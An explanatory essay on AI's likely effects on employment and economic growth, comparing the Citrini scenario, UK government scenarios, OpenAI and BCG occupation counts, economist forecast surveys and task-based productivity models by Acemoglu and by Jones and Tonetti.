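Smith complained that Citrini Research used no explicit model of the economy, so readers can't see why the economy crashes in its scenario. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, built a model with a mechanism similar to Citrini's. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while rich owners of capital save a larger share of their income as it rises. AI gradually raises the owners' share of income from 40 to 43 percent, and raises potential output by 10 percent.

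The outcome depends on how the central bank sets interest rates. If it keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, output ends up about 7 percent lower by the paper's formula. The fall is much larger than the 2.5 percent in the simple example because workers spend every dollar. Output has to fall until the owners' total income returns to its starting level. If the central bank instead sets rates to keep everyone employed, output rises by the full 10 percent. Workers consume less at first because their share of income has dropped, but more than before once firms have added enough equipment.

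Economists can therefore model a slump without assuming extreme automation. Citadel Securities argues that a lasting fall in demand would require near-total replacement of labour, among other conditions, but Fornaro and Wolf get a slump from a shift of 3 percent of income, provided the central bank does nothing. The economist Brad DeLong, quoted in the journalist Josh Barro's newsletter, called the idea that useful AI could crash the economy "a conjuring trick, not an argument". His verdict is too dismissive, although Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump either and describe their numbers as highly speculative.

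Fornaro and Wolf also find two limits on interest-rate policy. In the early years, automation reduces the demand for labour, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers seldom cut pay in dollars, so real wages fall through higher prices, and the central bank has to choose between inflation and unemployment. Later, weak spending by workers may push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, and central banks have little room to cut rates that far. They recommend employment subsidies or cuts in taxes on labour, which hold down firms' costs and support workers' incomes.

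In the memo, rate cuts can't help because AI keeps making human intelligence less valuable. That would be a good reason to expect lower pay for office workers, but not a shortage of customers across the whole economy, since cheaper borrowing can still raise spending on houses, equipment and everything else. By leaving the spiral out, Korinek and colleagues in effect assume that policy keeps spending high enough to match what the economy can produce.

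### Slow adoption and competing AI sellers

Governments and central banks would have more time to respond if companies adopted AI slowly. John Loeber writes in *Contra Citrini7* that when he sold software to insurance brokerages, change always took much longer than anyone expected. Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, and Akhil Rajan, a law student, write in Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* that automated telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States kept working until the 1980s.

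Citadel Securities adds that replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than AI uses now. If demand pushed the price of computing above the cost of a person, firms would keep the person. Citadel also points to steady rates of daily AI use at work and an 11 percent rise in job postings for software engineers, though figures from February 2026 are weak evidence about 2028. *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought* is sympathetic to the memo but still finds 10.2 percent unemployment surprisingly early.

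The Rajans think Citrini is too pessimistic about speed but may not be pessimistic enough about who profits. In one of their scenarios, a few AI companies pull ahead and charge high prices. Customers still pay because AI lets them cut staff, and most of the gains go to the AI companies' shareholders and small workforces. In the other, AI products are nearly interchangeable, so they are cheap. Office workers may lose just as many jobs, but the firms that use AI can cut prices, sell more and hire elsewhere.

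In the example, the same 3 percent of GDP goes to a few shareholders in one of the Rajans' scenarios and to ordinary customers in the other. The shareholders would save much of it, while the customers would spend more of it. The Rajans think current trends favour competition, and suggest that governments could protect it by regulating AI prices or by refusing to shield AI developers from imitators. They also warn that if a government cut into a dominant company's profits, the company might not be able to service the debts it had taken on to build its systems.

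### The UK government's five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science wrote its stories so that departments could test policies against them. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set that the office drafted in 2023. More than 70 experts contributed to the original set, and Korinek was among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on the new one. The scenarios have no probabilities and leave out any response by the UK government.

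Officials scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: AI's capability, access to it, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The 2023 set treated displacement as part of adoption, but the office separated them to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs. A displacement score of 1 means AI mostly helps workers and creates many new roles, and 5 means it mostly replaces them and creates fewer new roles. The score therefore combines what Korinek and colleagues call the automation share and the new-task ratio.

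| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Displacement | Jobs by 2030 | UK growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | Losses mainly in junior roles, or less hiring | Minimal gain |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | Layoffs in technology, finance and professional services; most people find new work, often for less pay | Considerable gain |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | Unemployment stable, many new roles | Boom |
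| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | Unemployment at recession-era levels | Gains almost cancelled out |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | Unemployment above recession levels | As fast as in the post-war boom |

AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and in both it can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and firms use AI to produce more. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, and most firms automate many of the roles that people could do remotely. The two scenarios illustrate that capability alone does not determine job losses. But access and global cooperation also differ between them, so a reader can't tell how much each difference affects job losses.

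In the two scenarios with the heaviest displacement, the sudden change comes from 2029 onwards. Large companies can operate with very few staff, and entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors. Only half of the people AI replaces find new work, much of it worse paid and less secure. That is close to the share in Anthropic's extreme scenario. The Government Office for Science gives no unemployment rate, and "recession-era" is a loose description because UK unemployment peaked at about 8.5 percent after the 2008 crisis but near 12 percent in the 1980s.

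Citrini's spiral appears in Transformation Economy, where unemployment and falling wages cut consumer spending enough to cancel almost all of the growth AI would have brought. Britain is more exposed to this than the United States because much of the profit goes to foreign AI companies, so Britain can rely less on the owners spending or investing that profit at home. If the owners in the earlier example lived abroad and spent nothing in Britain, the first-round gap would be 2.1 percent of GDP instead of 1.2.

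Even more people lose their jobs in Take-Off, but wealthy households' spending and an investment boom keep the economy growing. The scenario doesn't explain why so much of that money stays in Britain when American companies still control the leading AI systems. Rich customers bid up the price of manual and face-to-face work, much as pay outside office work rises in Anthropic's model. In Transformation Economy, by contrast, displaced people move into care, hospitality and construction after 2030 at much lower wages.

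The office acknowledges some of these weaknesses. Its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, but it notes that legal, organisational or cultural barriers could prevent this and reduce job losses. It also says officials are doing further modelling of AI's effect on productivity and growth.

The World Economic Forum took a simpler approach in January 2026. Its four scenarios for jobs in 2030 depend on whether AI advances gradually or exponentially and whether many or few workers have the skills to use it. Exponential progress leads to "Supercharged Progress" if workers are ready and an "Age of Displacement" if they aren't. Gradual progress leads to a "Co-Pilot Economy" if they are ready and "Stalled Progress" if they aren't. These assumptions make training very important, but it would help less if AI learned new tasks faster than people could.

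### What a story can show and what it can't test

Citrini's memo connects effects that economists usually model separately or not at all. One company's layoffs reduce another's software revenue because the software is sold per user. Well-paid people live on savings for two or three quarters after losing their jobs, so spending data look healthy until the damage has spread. Tax receipts fall just as more people need support. A bank or finance ministry can check its own exposure to each of these effects without accepting the rest of the memo. The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted three of the UK scenarios to its own work in this way.

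Nobody can change one assumption in these stories and see what follows. If companies in the memo adopted AI half as fast, unemployment in June 2028 would presumably be below 10.2 percent, but the memo gives no way to calculate how far below. In the UK scenarios, experts choose the displacement score at the start, so job losses are an assumption, whereas Anthropic's model calculates them. Detail makes a story more convincing but also less likely, since a crash that requires software defaults, failing insurers and falling house prices happens only if all three do.

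The memo's dates allow a limited test. US unemployment of 4.0 percent in November 2026 is consistent with the memo, because its headline rate is also calm at that point. The harder test comes in 2027, when the memo describes a recession by the second quarter and a surge in benefit claims in the third. If neither happens by then, Citrini Research's timing will have been wrong. The reason could be slow adoption, cheaper services or quick action by the Federal Reserve, and the memo gives no way to tell which.

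## Counting jobs at risk by occupation: OpenAI and BCG

OpenAI and the consultancy BCG judged AI's effect on each occupation separately, then added up the jobs in the occupations that looked vulnerable. This gives much more detail than Anthropic's two groups of workers, because the estimates for bookkeepers and lawyers can differ. But the method leaves out how changes in one occupation affect others. If thousands of bookkeepers lose their jobs, the count doesn't include their competition for other work, their lower spending, or what customers do with the money they save on bookkeeping.

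### OpenAI's three questions

In *The AI jobs transition framework* (2026), Alex Martin Richmond, an economist at OpenAI, sorted 921 US occupations with about 148 million jobs. OpenAI sells ChatGPT, so it has an interest in how the results look. Richmond asked three questions about each occupation.

1. Can AI do a meaningful share of the work? Richmond used the ratings from 2023 that also lie behind Anthropic's 2030 values for reach. The cutoff is about 15 hours of a 40-hour week. Occupations below it go into a group with "less immediate change".
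2. Is a person still central to the work? OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 decided whether the job needs someone to be physically present, to take legal responsibility, or to build a relationship. Court reporters score near the top for exposure to AI, but most US jurisdictions require a human to certify each transcript.
3. If the price falls, will customers buy enough extra to keep everyone busy? GPT-5.4 estimated how much more people would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10 percent. Richmond combined the labour that AI saves with the labour that extra sales require, and an occupation can grow if the total is above zero.

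*The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* (Richmond, 2026), a European version, gives the order of the decisions. Exposed occupations with a positive total go into the growing group, whether or not they need a person. The rest "reorganise" if a person is central or if the predicted fall is half a percent or less. Otherwise, they face automation risk.

| Group | Share of US jobs | Working time on tasks AI could affect | Working time on those tasks, adjusted for ChatGPT use |
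|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90% | 24% |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 67% | 15% |
| Could grow | 12% | 72% | 23% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27% | 6% |

The last column shows which kinds of work people bring to ChatGPT, not how much of their work they do with it. Richmond counted a task as fully used if its share of work-related ChatGPT conversations was at least as large as its share of US working hours, so the column would not change if everyone used ChatGPT twice as much for the same mix of tasks. The 24 percent for at-risk jobs therefore doesn't mean that people in those jobs do 24 percent of their work with AI. The at-risk and growing groups have almost the same figure, so it is of little help in telling which of the two an occupation belongs to. That depends on the second and third questions, both of which a language model answered.

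Richmond calls the demand estimates structured approximations and checks a few of them against published research. The estimates for teachers are 0.3 to 0.45, while a study of Wisconsin found 0.72. Richmond describes these results as largely consistent. They measure slightly different things, but the gap is large enough to matter when occupations are grouped by the sign of a small number.

### A bookkeeper and a software developer

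Bookkeeping clerks easily pass the first test because AI can do most of their work. On the second, no rule requires a human to reconcile a ledger. On the third, a firm would not need much more bookkeeping if it became cheaper, because the firm would still have only one set of books. Richmond places these clerks in the at-risk group.

Software developers are also highly exposed, and GPT-5.4 rated demand for their work among the most responsive to price. Many companies have long lists of software they would like but can't afford. If enough of it becomes worth building, the number of developers grows even though each one produces more.

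The arithmetic is the same for both. If output per worker rises by 50 percent, 100 people can produce what 150 did, so sales have to rise by 50 percent to keep all 100 in work. If sales don't change, the employer needs only 67.

The rise in sales depends on how far the price falls and on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise for each one percent fall in price. The table shows the results for 100 workers. In the middle column, labour is the only cost and customers receive the whole saving, so the price falls by a third. In the last column, wages make up 60 percent of the price, so the price falls by only a fifth.

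| Elasticity of demand | Jobs left if the price falls by a third | Jobs left if the price falls by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 89 | 78 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 83 |
| 1.5 | 122 | 93 |
| 1.8 | 138 | 100 |

Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 for bookkeeping and 1.5 for software. In the middle column, the bookkeepers lose 18 jobs and the developers gain 22. In the last column, the developers lose jobs too, because rent, equipment and profit margins have not fallen. They would need an elasticity of about 1.8 to break even, which is the top of the scale on Richmond's chart of occupations. The cost of the AI would raise the break-even point further.

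The typical occupation is far from that, since Richmond puts the median elasticity at about 0.7 in the European version. Richmond also notes that nobody has separately observed how much of a productivity gain reaches customers as lower prices. The 12 percent figure for jobs in the growing group therefore depends on uncertain estimates of both demand and how far prices fall.

The arithmetic also assumes that people do the extra work. If AI does most of its work alone, office jobs grow in Anthropic's model only when the elasticity is much higher than 1. A higher elasticity also limits the rise in unemployment in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), which simulates hiring when AI workers apply for jobs alongside people. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity is 1.5, by 0.7 points when it is 4 and by 0.3 points when it is 8, although AI does about a third of the work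 in each case. Firms put AI into new positions when they can grow and replace existing employees with it when they can't.

### BCG's 10 to 15 percent

BCG estimated in 2026 that AI could eliminate 10 to 15 percent of US jobs "five years from now—or perhaps further in the future". That is roughly 17 to 25 million of the 165 million jobs in its data. BCG sells advice to chief executives and ends its article with steps they should take, so it has a commercial reason to present the change as large but manageable.

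BCG started with about 1,500 roles and estimated the share of working time in each that goes to tasks AI could automate. A task counts if it needs no physical presence or delicate personal judgement, follows documented rules, and uses data that AI can access. The average share was 40 percent, and BCG looked for job losses only among roles above that level, which hold 43 percent of jobs. It then asked whether AI would replace or help the workers in those roles, and whether demand could grow. Unlike OpenAI, it judged demand using government data on industry prices, output and job openings.

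| BCG's group | Share of US jobs | AI's role | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted | 12% | Replaces workers | Limited |
| Divergent | 12% | Replaces workers | Can expand |
| Rebalanced | 14% | Helps workers | Limited |
| Amplified | 5% | Helps workers | Can expand |
| Enabled | 23% | Helps with some tasks | Not a factor |
| Limited exposure | 34% | Little effect | Not a factor |

Only substituted and divergent roles lose jobs in the estimate. For substituted roles, BCG calculated the losses by multiplying the number of jobs by the share of the work that AI can automate. For divergent roles, it did the same, then multiplied the result by 0.5 to 1 to allow for growing demand. If AI could automate 60 percent of the work in both groups, losses in substituted roles would equal 7.2 percent of all US jobs, and losses in divergent roles 3.6 to 7.2 percent. The total, 10.8 to 14.4 percent, is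 close to BCG's range.

Two choices in this calculation raise the estimate. BCG assumes that demand can offset at most half of the losses in a divergent role, so no role in that group can gain jobs. BCG also expects AI to create a "meaningful number" of jobs but doesn't subtract them from the losses. The 10 to 15 percent is therefore a gross loss, and the net loss could be much smaller.

BCG lowered its estimate by assuming that AI would get no better than the models available when it did the analysis. It said it would have to revisit the method if AI could reliably do open-ended work that calls for judgement. For example, BCG puts software engineering in the amplified group, but warns that better AI agents could move it to the divergent group, where a small number of senior engineers would produce far more.

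### The same occupation in different groups

OpenAI and BCG often disagree about particular occupations, and OpenAI's own assessments have been inconsistent. The first column below draws on accounts of Richmond's report in Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) and Kollmeyer's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*. The second comes from OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), published nine days after the Axios article.

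| Occupation | OpenAI's report | OpenAI's post | BCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Could grow | Will reorganise | Stable or growing |
| Teachers | Less immediate change | Will reorganise | Limited exposure |
| Lawyers | Will reorganise | Will reorganise | Many stable or growing |
| Financial analysts | Will reorganise | Will reorganise | Some substituted |
| Customer service staff | Higher automation risk | Not listed | Substituted |

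OpenAI and BCG agree about customer service, where the work is routine and cheaper calls don't make people phone more often. They disagree about professionals, whose jobs mix routine work with judgement and whose customers might or might not want more of their work if it were cheaper. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that even measures of exposure, the first step in both methods, differ. The totals are probably more reliable than the classification of any one occupation, because some of the errors cancel out.

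### Why a count of jobs can't give an unemployment rate

Richmond says the groups "are not job-loss forecasts", and BCG says its analysis "is not intended to be an unemployment forecast". The disclaimers matter because an unemployment rate depends on when the jobs go, how widely firms use AI, and what happens to the people who held them.

Neither count has a firm date. Richmond's groups describe the "near term" without giving a year. Unemployment has risen less since early 2024 among the at-risk occupations than among those with less immediate change, but without a date this proves little. BCG gives four to five years in its methodology but allows for longer in its main text.

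Both analyses also leave out how far and how fast firms adopt AI. Richmond tested every occupation with the same 10 percent productivity gain, although a call centre may adopt AI years before a hospital. BCG multiplied jobs by the share of the work AI could do, which in effect assumes that firms will automate all of that work. Yet BCG reports that AI tools for call centres, though among the most mature, have reached only a limited part of the industry.

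The third omission matters most for unemployment. Suppose employers cut 12.5 percent of US jobs, the middle of BCG's range, at a steady pace, and everyone who loses a job looks for another. The number of additional unemployed people would peak at the monthly job losses multiplied by the months each person spends searching. The table shows how many percentage points this would add to the unemployment rate.

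| Period over which the jobs go | 3 months of search | 8 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 years | 0.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 2 years | 1.5 | 4.0 | 12.1 |

The number of lost jobs is the same in every cell, but the effect ranges from barely visible to an unemployment rate of about 16 percent. Eight months is the typical answer in Anthropic's public survey. Leaving vacancies unfilled would lower these figures, and a spending spiral like the one Citrini describes would raise them.

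The timing of past automation layoffs makes the bottom row more plausible. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found companies have historically delayed these layoffs until downturns. In a downturn, job losses that a count spreads over a decade might therefore happen within a couple of years.

*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million US workers may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. The range is 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast firms automate and how this affects demand for labour. McKinsey expects the economy to create more jobs than automation replaces, but only about one in seven of these workers could move into a growing job with little or no retraining. Roughly 85 percent of the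 growing jobs require a credential or certificate. These estimates give a much better idea of how hard the move would be than a count of jobs at risk alone, but they don't show how many people would be unemployed at any one time.

### Which tasks are left

Both methods add up the hours that AI can affect, as if the tasks in a job were independent. The main objection, noted in *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), is that two occupations with the same average exposure can fare differently if their tasks depend on one another.

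Imas and Shukla (2026), in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explain this with a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in which a job's output is the product of the quality of its tasks. Suppose a consultant spends two hours on each of four tasks. If AI does one of them as well as she did, she can spend a third more time on each of the other three. The model assumes that quality rises in proportion to time, so her output becomes 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33, or about 2.4 times what it was. Her output would rise even if AI did its task only half as well.

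That is surely too generous, since a third more time seldom makes a presentation a third better. But the underlying point holds for many professional jobs, and Richmond acknowledges that ignoring it may overstate how far AI replaces people. In the model, jobs built around one task are less protected. A long-haul driver has little else to do once a lorry can drive itself. Employers also gain more from automating the last task in a job than the first, because only the last one saves the whole salary. A consultant's job could therefore look secure for years and then disappear quickly.

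The boundaries between occupations can also move. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* classified a sample of work messages from ChatGPT's business users and found that 16.8 percent concerned tasks historically associated with another occupation, while 21.8 percent concerned tasks associated with the user's own. The rest were generic, such as writing emails. If a marketing manager writes her own software, a count by occupation will assign the effect to the wrong one.

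BCG expects pay to rise where AI helps workers and demand grows, and to fall where AI replaces them. David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT found that pay and employment often move in opposite directions. Their 2025 paper *Expertise* compares two jobs that computers changed a great deal.

| US occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
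| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Pay in the table is adjusted for inflation. Both occupations lost routine tasks, but of different kinds. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them with the problems that required training. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. In stockrooms, software took over the record-keeping and price calculations, which had been the skilled part, and left counting and shelving. Many more people could do that, so employment grew and pay fell.

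To test this more widely, Autor and Thompson compared the task lists of 303 occupations four decades apart. They measured expertise by how specialised the words in each task description were. According to their essay *Beyond Job Displacement*, pay rose by 18 percent when an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between occupations.

They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk became so productive that employers had no use for the extra work. This is the bookkeeping case in OpenAI's framework. Their model rules it out by assuming that demand is elastic. Falling demand alone would normally hold pay down, but these clerks' pay rose by 39 percent, so a change in who could do the job probably played a part.

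The same AI tool can have both effects within one occupation. AI that writes routine code removes the easy part of a senior engineer's job and leaves the design work, but it takes over the skilled part of a junior engineer's job. Autor and Thompson expect this to lower entry-level pay, though it might also let more people into the field. If AI can diagnose illnesses, doctors may earn less while nurse practitioners take on more of the work and earn more, provided the law allows it.

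Job growth in an occupation is therefore not always good for the people already in it. The number of inventory clerks grew strongly in the computer age, but their hourly pay fell by 13 percent, which a count of jobs would not show.

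## Economists' estimates and forecasts under fast AI progress

OpenAI and BCG both stopped short of forecasting unemployment. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed other people for forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Several of the team are from the Forecasting Research Institute. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public.

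The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the invited experts finished it. Two of the 69 economists came from the survey's list of well-known names. The results therefore reflect the views of economists willing to spend a working day on the subject, weighted to match the experience and location of those invited.

### Forecasts that assume rapid progress

Respondents first forecast the economy as they expected it to develop, then again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can compete with the best human workers and surpass them by the end of 2030. Its work is at least as good as that of any freelance software engineer, customer service agent, paralegal or bookkeeper. AI can write a prize-winning novel, and robots can clean up in any kitchen. The scenario requires AI and robots to do these things reliably and for no more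 than a human professional would cost in 2025.

The scenario describes only what AI can do. Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration could still delay its use. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and slow progress 39 percent.

| Economists' median forecast | Overall view | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
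|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| GDP growth per year, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Participation rate, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 59.3% |
| Participation rate, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate, 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Unemployment rate, 2050 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Labour share, 2030 | 54.3% | 55.0% | 52.0% |
| Labour share, 2050 | 50.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |

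These effects are small for such capable AI. Five years of growth at 3.3 percent instead of 2.0 percent would leave GDP about 6.5 percent higher. That gain is a little less than in Anthropic's substantial scenario and a fifth of the gain in its extreme one. The typical economist expects unemployment of only 6 percent even in 2050, while the typical AI expert expects 7 percent in 2030 and 8 percent in 2050.

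Timing explains part of this for 2030, because respondents had to imagine what AI could do at the end of that year but forecast participation and unemployment for its start. Karger and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on past data, which the survey website displayed prominently.

The median forecasts don't show how uncertain the economists were. Each respondent also gave an unemployment rate that they thought had only a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded. Under rapid progress, the economists' median answer for 2030 was 9.9 percent, but a quarter of them said 12 percent or more. The 11.9 percent in Anthropic's extreme scenario is therefore higher than most, but not all, of these economists consider plausible.

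The economists also disagree with Anthropic's model about who loses work. Under rapid progress, they expect white-collar industries to employ 20 or 21 percent of the labour force in both 2030 and 2050, about the same as in 2025. They expect the share in construction, manufacturing and similar industries to fall from 13 percent to 8 percent by 2050. One reason for the disagreement is that the survey's scenario includes very capable robots, while in Anthropic's model AI affects only cognitive work. Another is that Karger and colleagues classify workers by industry, so they count everyone in finance, information or business services as white-collar, but not an accountant at a hospital. Superforecasters and AI experts expect the white-collar share to fall to 16 and 18 percent respectively by 2050.

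### Why participation falls more than unemployment

The unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, and very few people look for twenty years. Someone whose occupation disappears eventually finds another job, retires, goes back to college or stops looking.

In their written explanations, many economists expected people to leave the labour force because their skills had become obsolete. Others thought that people in a much richer country would choose more leisure. One doubted that any US government could survive unemployment above 15 or 20 percent, and so expected the government to provide an income that did not depend on having a job. Ageing lowers participation in every scenario, so comparing rapid with slow progress measures the effect of AI better than comparing 2050 with today.

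On that comparison, the economists' medians imply the following changes for every 1,000 adults.

| Change from slow to rapid progress, per 1,000 adults | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| People with jobs | −27 | −45 |
| People unemployed | +5 | +3 |
| People outside the labour force | +22 | +42 |

About four fifths of the people left without jobs by faster AI in 2030, and more than nine tenths in 2050, would not be looking for work. Karger and colleagues count the fall in labour force participation by 2050, roughly 10 million people, as lost jobs, although some of these people would presumably have chosen to stop working. The table combines medians from separate questions, so it does not show what any one economist believes.

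Korinek and colleagues keep the labour force fixed, so comparing their unemployment rates directly with the survey's is misleading. If everyone who left the labour force because of AI counted as unemployed, the surveyed economists' rates under rapid progress would be about 9.4 percent in 2030 and 12.7 percent in 2050. These rates are much closer to Anthropic's extreme scenario than the unadjusted 6 percent is.

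If four fifths of the additional jobless people in the extreme scenario stopped looking for work, the scenario's unemployment rate would be a little under 6 percent, below the 8.5 percent implied by the government's survey of displaced workers. Judged only by the headline unemployment rate, a severe loss of white-collar jobs could look much like the mild outcome most economists expect.

Assuming a fixed labour force also overstates the recovery. In Anthropic's model, everyone who leaves office work eventually takes another job and adds to output. If several million people left the labour force permanently instead, builders and care homes would have fewer people to hire, and GDP would rise by less.

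### Acemoglu's estimate

The survey respondents gave reasons but no calculation. Acemoglu's well-known low estimate is a multiplication that anyone can redo. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the same theorem as Korinek and colleagues:

productivity rise ≈ share of GDP from tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

The working-paper version of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year.

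*AI Economics* (2026) splits the formula into four factors: the share of paid work AI can do, the fraction of that work where using AI pays off, labour's share of costs, and the gain on each task. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses 19.9 percent for the share of work and 57 percent for labour's share of costs. With those values, the other two factors must multiply to about 6 percent to give a result of 0.66 percent. For example, firms might find AI worth using for a quarter of the work it can do, and save a little under a quarter of the labour cost on that work.

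The formula can give a large estimate, such as about 14 percent with the inputs of Anthropic's extreme scenario. Karger and colleagues cite another task-based estimate, by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, depending on adoption and on how many tasks are profitable to automate.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* estimates that productivity will rise 20 percent over a decade by using a 175 percent gain on each task in Acemoglu's formula and assuming that AI is cost-effective wherever it can do the work. The 175 percent is too high because it measures extra output, while the formula needs a cost saving. A worker who gets 175 percent more done spends 64 percent less time on each task, and a 64 percent saving gives a productivity rise of about 7 percent, which is still ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

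Inputs like Acemoglu's would also lead to small job losses in Anthropic's model. If AI took over a quarter of that 19.9 percent, or about 5 percent of all work, without human help and without creating new tasks, cognitive employment would be about 3 percent lower under the model's formula.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu makes claims about AI's total effect on the economy while excluding the most important ways AI could affect it. Its main example is research. If more scientific fields could make progress by using large amounts of computing power, productivity growth might double, and a formula for savings on existing tasks would not capture this.

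The objection is fair for the long run but weaker for 2030, because the research channel in Anthropic's model still adds almost nothing that year. Research would matter by then mainly if it quickly produced better AI, so Acemoglu's estimate is best read as what happens if AI stays close to the abilities reflected in his inputs.

### The hardest tasks and the speed of growth

Jones and Tonetti find small effects for a different reason. They allow machines to keep improving and take over more tasks, but the remaining tasks limit the overall gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones as pointing out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but the person using it is not 100 million times more productive.

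The arithmetic of weak links shows why. Suppose that a set of tasks accounting for a share s of spending becomes free and unlimited. With a task substitution elasticity of 0.5, as in Anthropic's model, and everything else unchanged,

output = 1 / (1 − s) times its old level

If the workers and equipment that did those tasks move to the other tasks, output rises more, to 1 / (1 − s)² times its old level.

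| Share of spending on tasks that become free | Rise in output, nothing else changes | Rise in output, freed workers and equipment move |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 11% | 23% |
| 30% | 43% | 104% |
| 50% | 100% | 300% |
| 90% | 900% | 9,900% |

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country only 2 to 4 percent richer. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth accelerates only once AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit overall output.

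Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Productivity at a task therefore grows faster once the task is automated. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave, attributes about half of past growth to automation. But as a task gets cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements to it add less to growth.

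When Jones and Tonetti run this model forward, output is 4 percent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports these figures and argues that the model's design produces much of the result. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks together, although companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. Its parameter values come from more than 40 years of data, nearly all of it from before modern AI. It also has no digital workers, so the slow growth of the human workforce limits economic growth. That limit would weaken if firms could add AI workers as they now add machines.

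Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) differs from Jones and Tonetti's work mostly on timing. In their fastest simulation, where all machines improve as quickly as computer chips have, economic growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

As its critics say, the model can't show whether AI will get past the bottlenecks, because it takes the pace of automation largely from the past. Economy-wide evidence on substitution still supports the assumption of bottlenecks. The assumption that only people will be able to do the scarce tasks is weaker.

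That assumption also matters for jobs. Tasks beyond AI's abilities slow growth, but they also provide new work for displaced office workers, and they are why pay outside office work rises by a third in Anthropic's extreme scenario. If AI and robots learned those tasks as well, the economy would grow much faster, but displaced workers would have fewer jobs to move into. Rapid growth is therefore unlikely to coincide with an easy move to other work.

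### The alarmed, the patient and the excited

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts the best-known views on AI and jobs into three groups. The groups differ on when AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strongly it will create new jobs.

| Group | Examples | AI does many work tasks reliably | Creation of new jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
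| Alarmed | Dario Amodei, Anton Korinek | Within 5–10 years | Weak |
| Patient | Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor; Acemoglu | After more than 10 years | Moderate |
| Excited | Investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan; David Autor | Members disagree | Strong |

Large job losses by 2030 require both fast adoption and few new tasks, since either slow adoption or a good supply of new tasks would remove more than half of the loss in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

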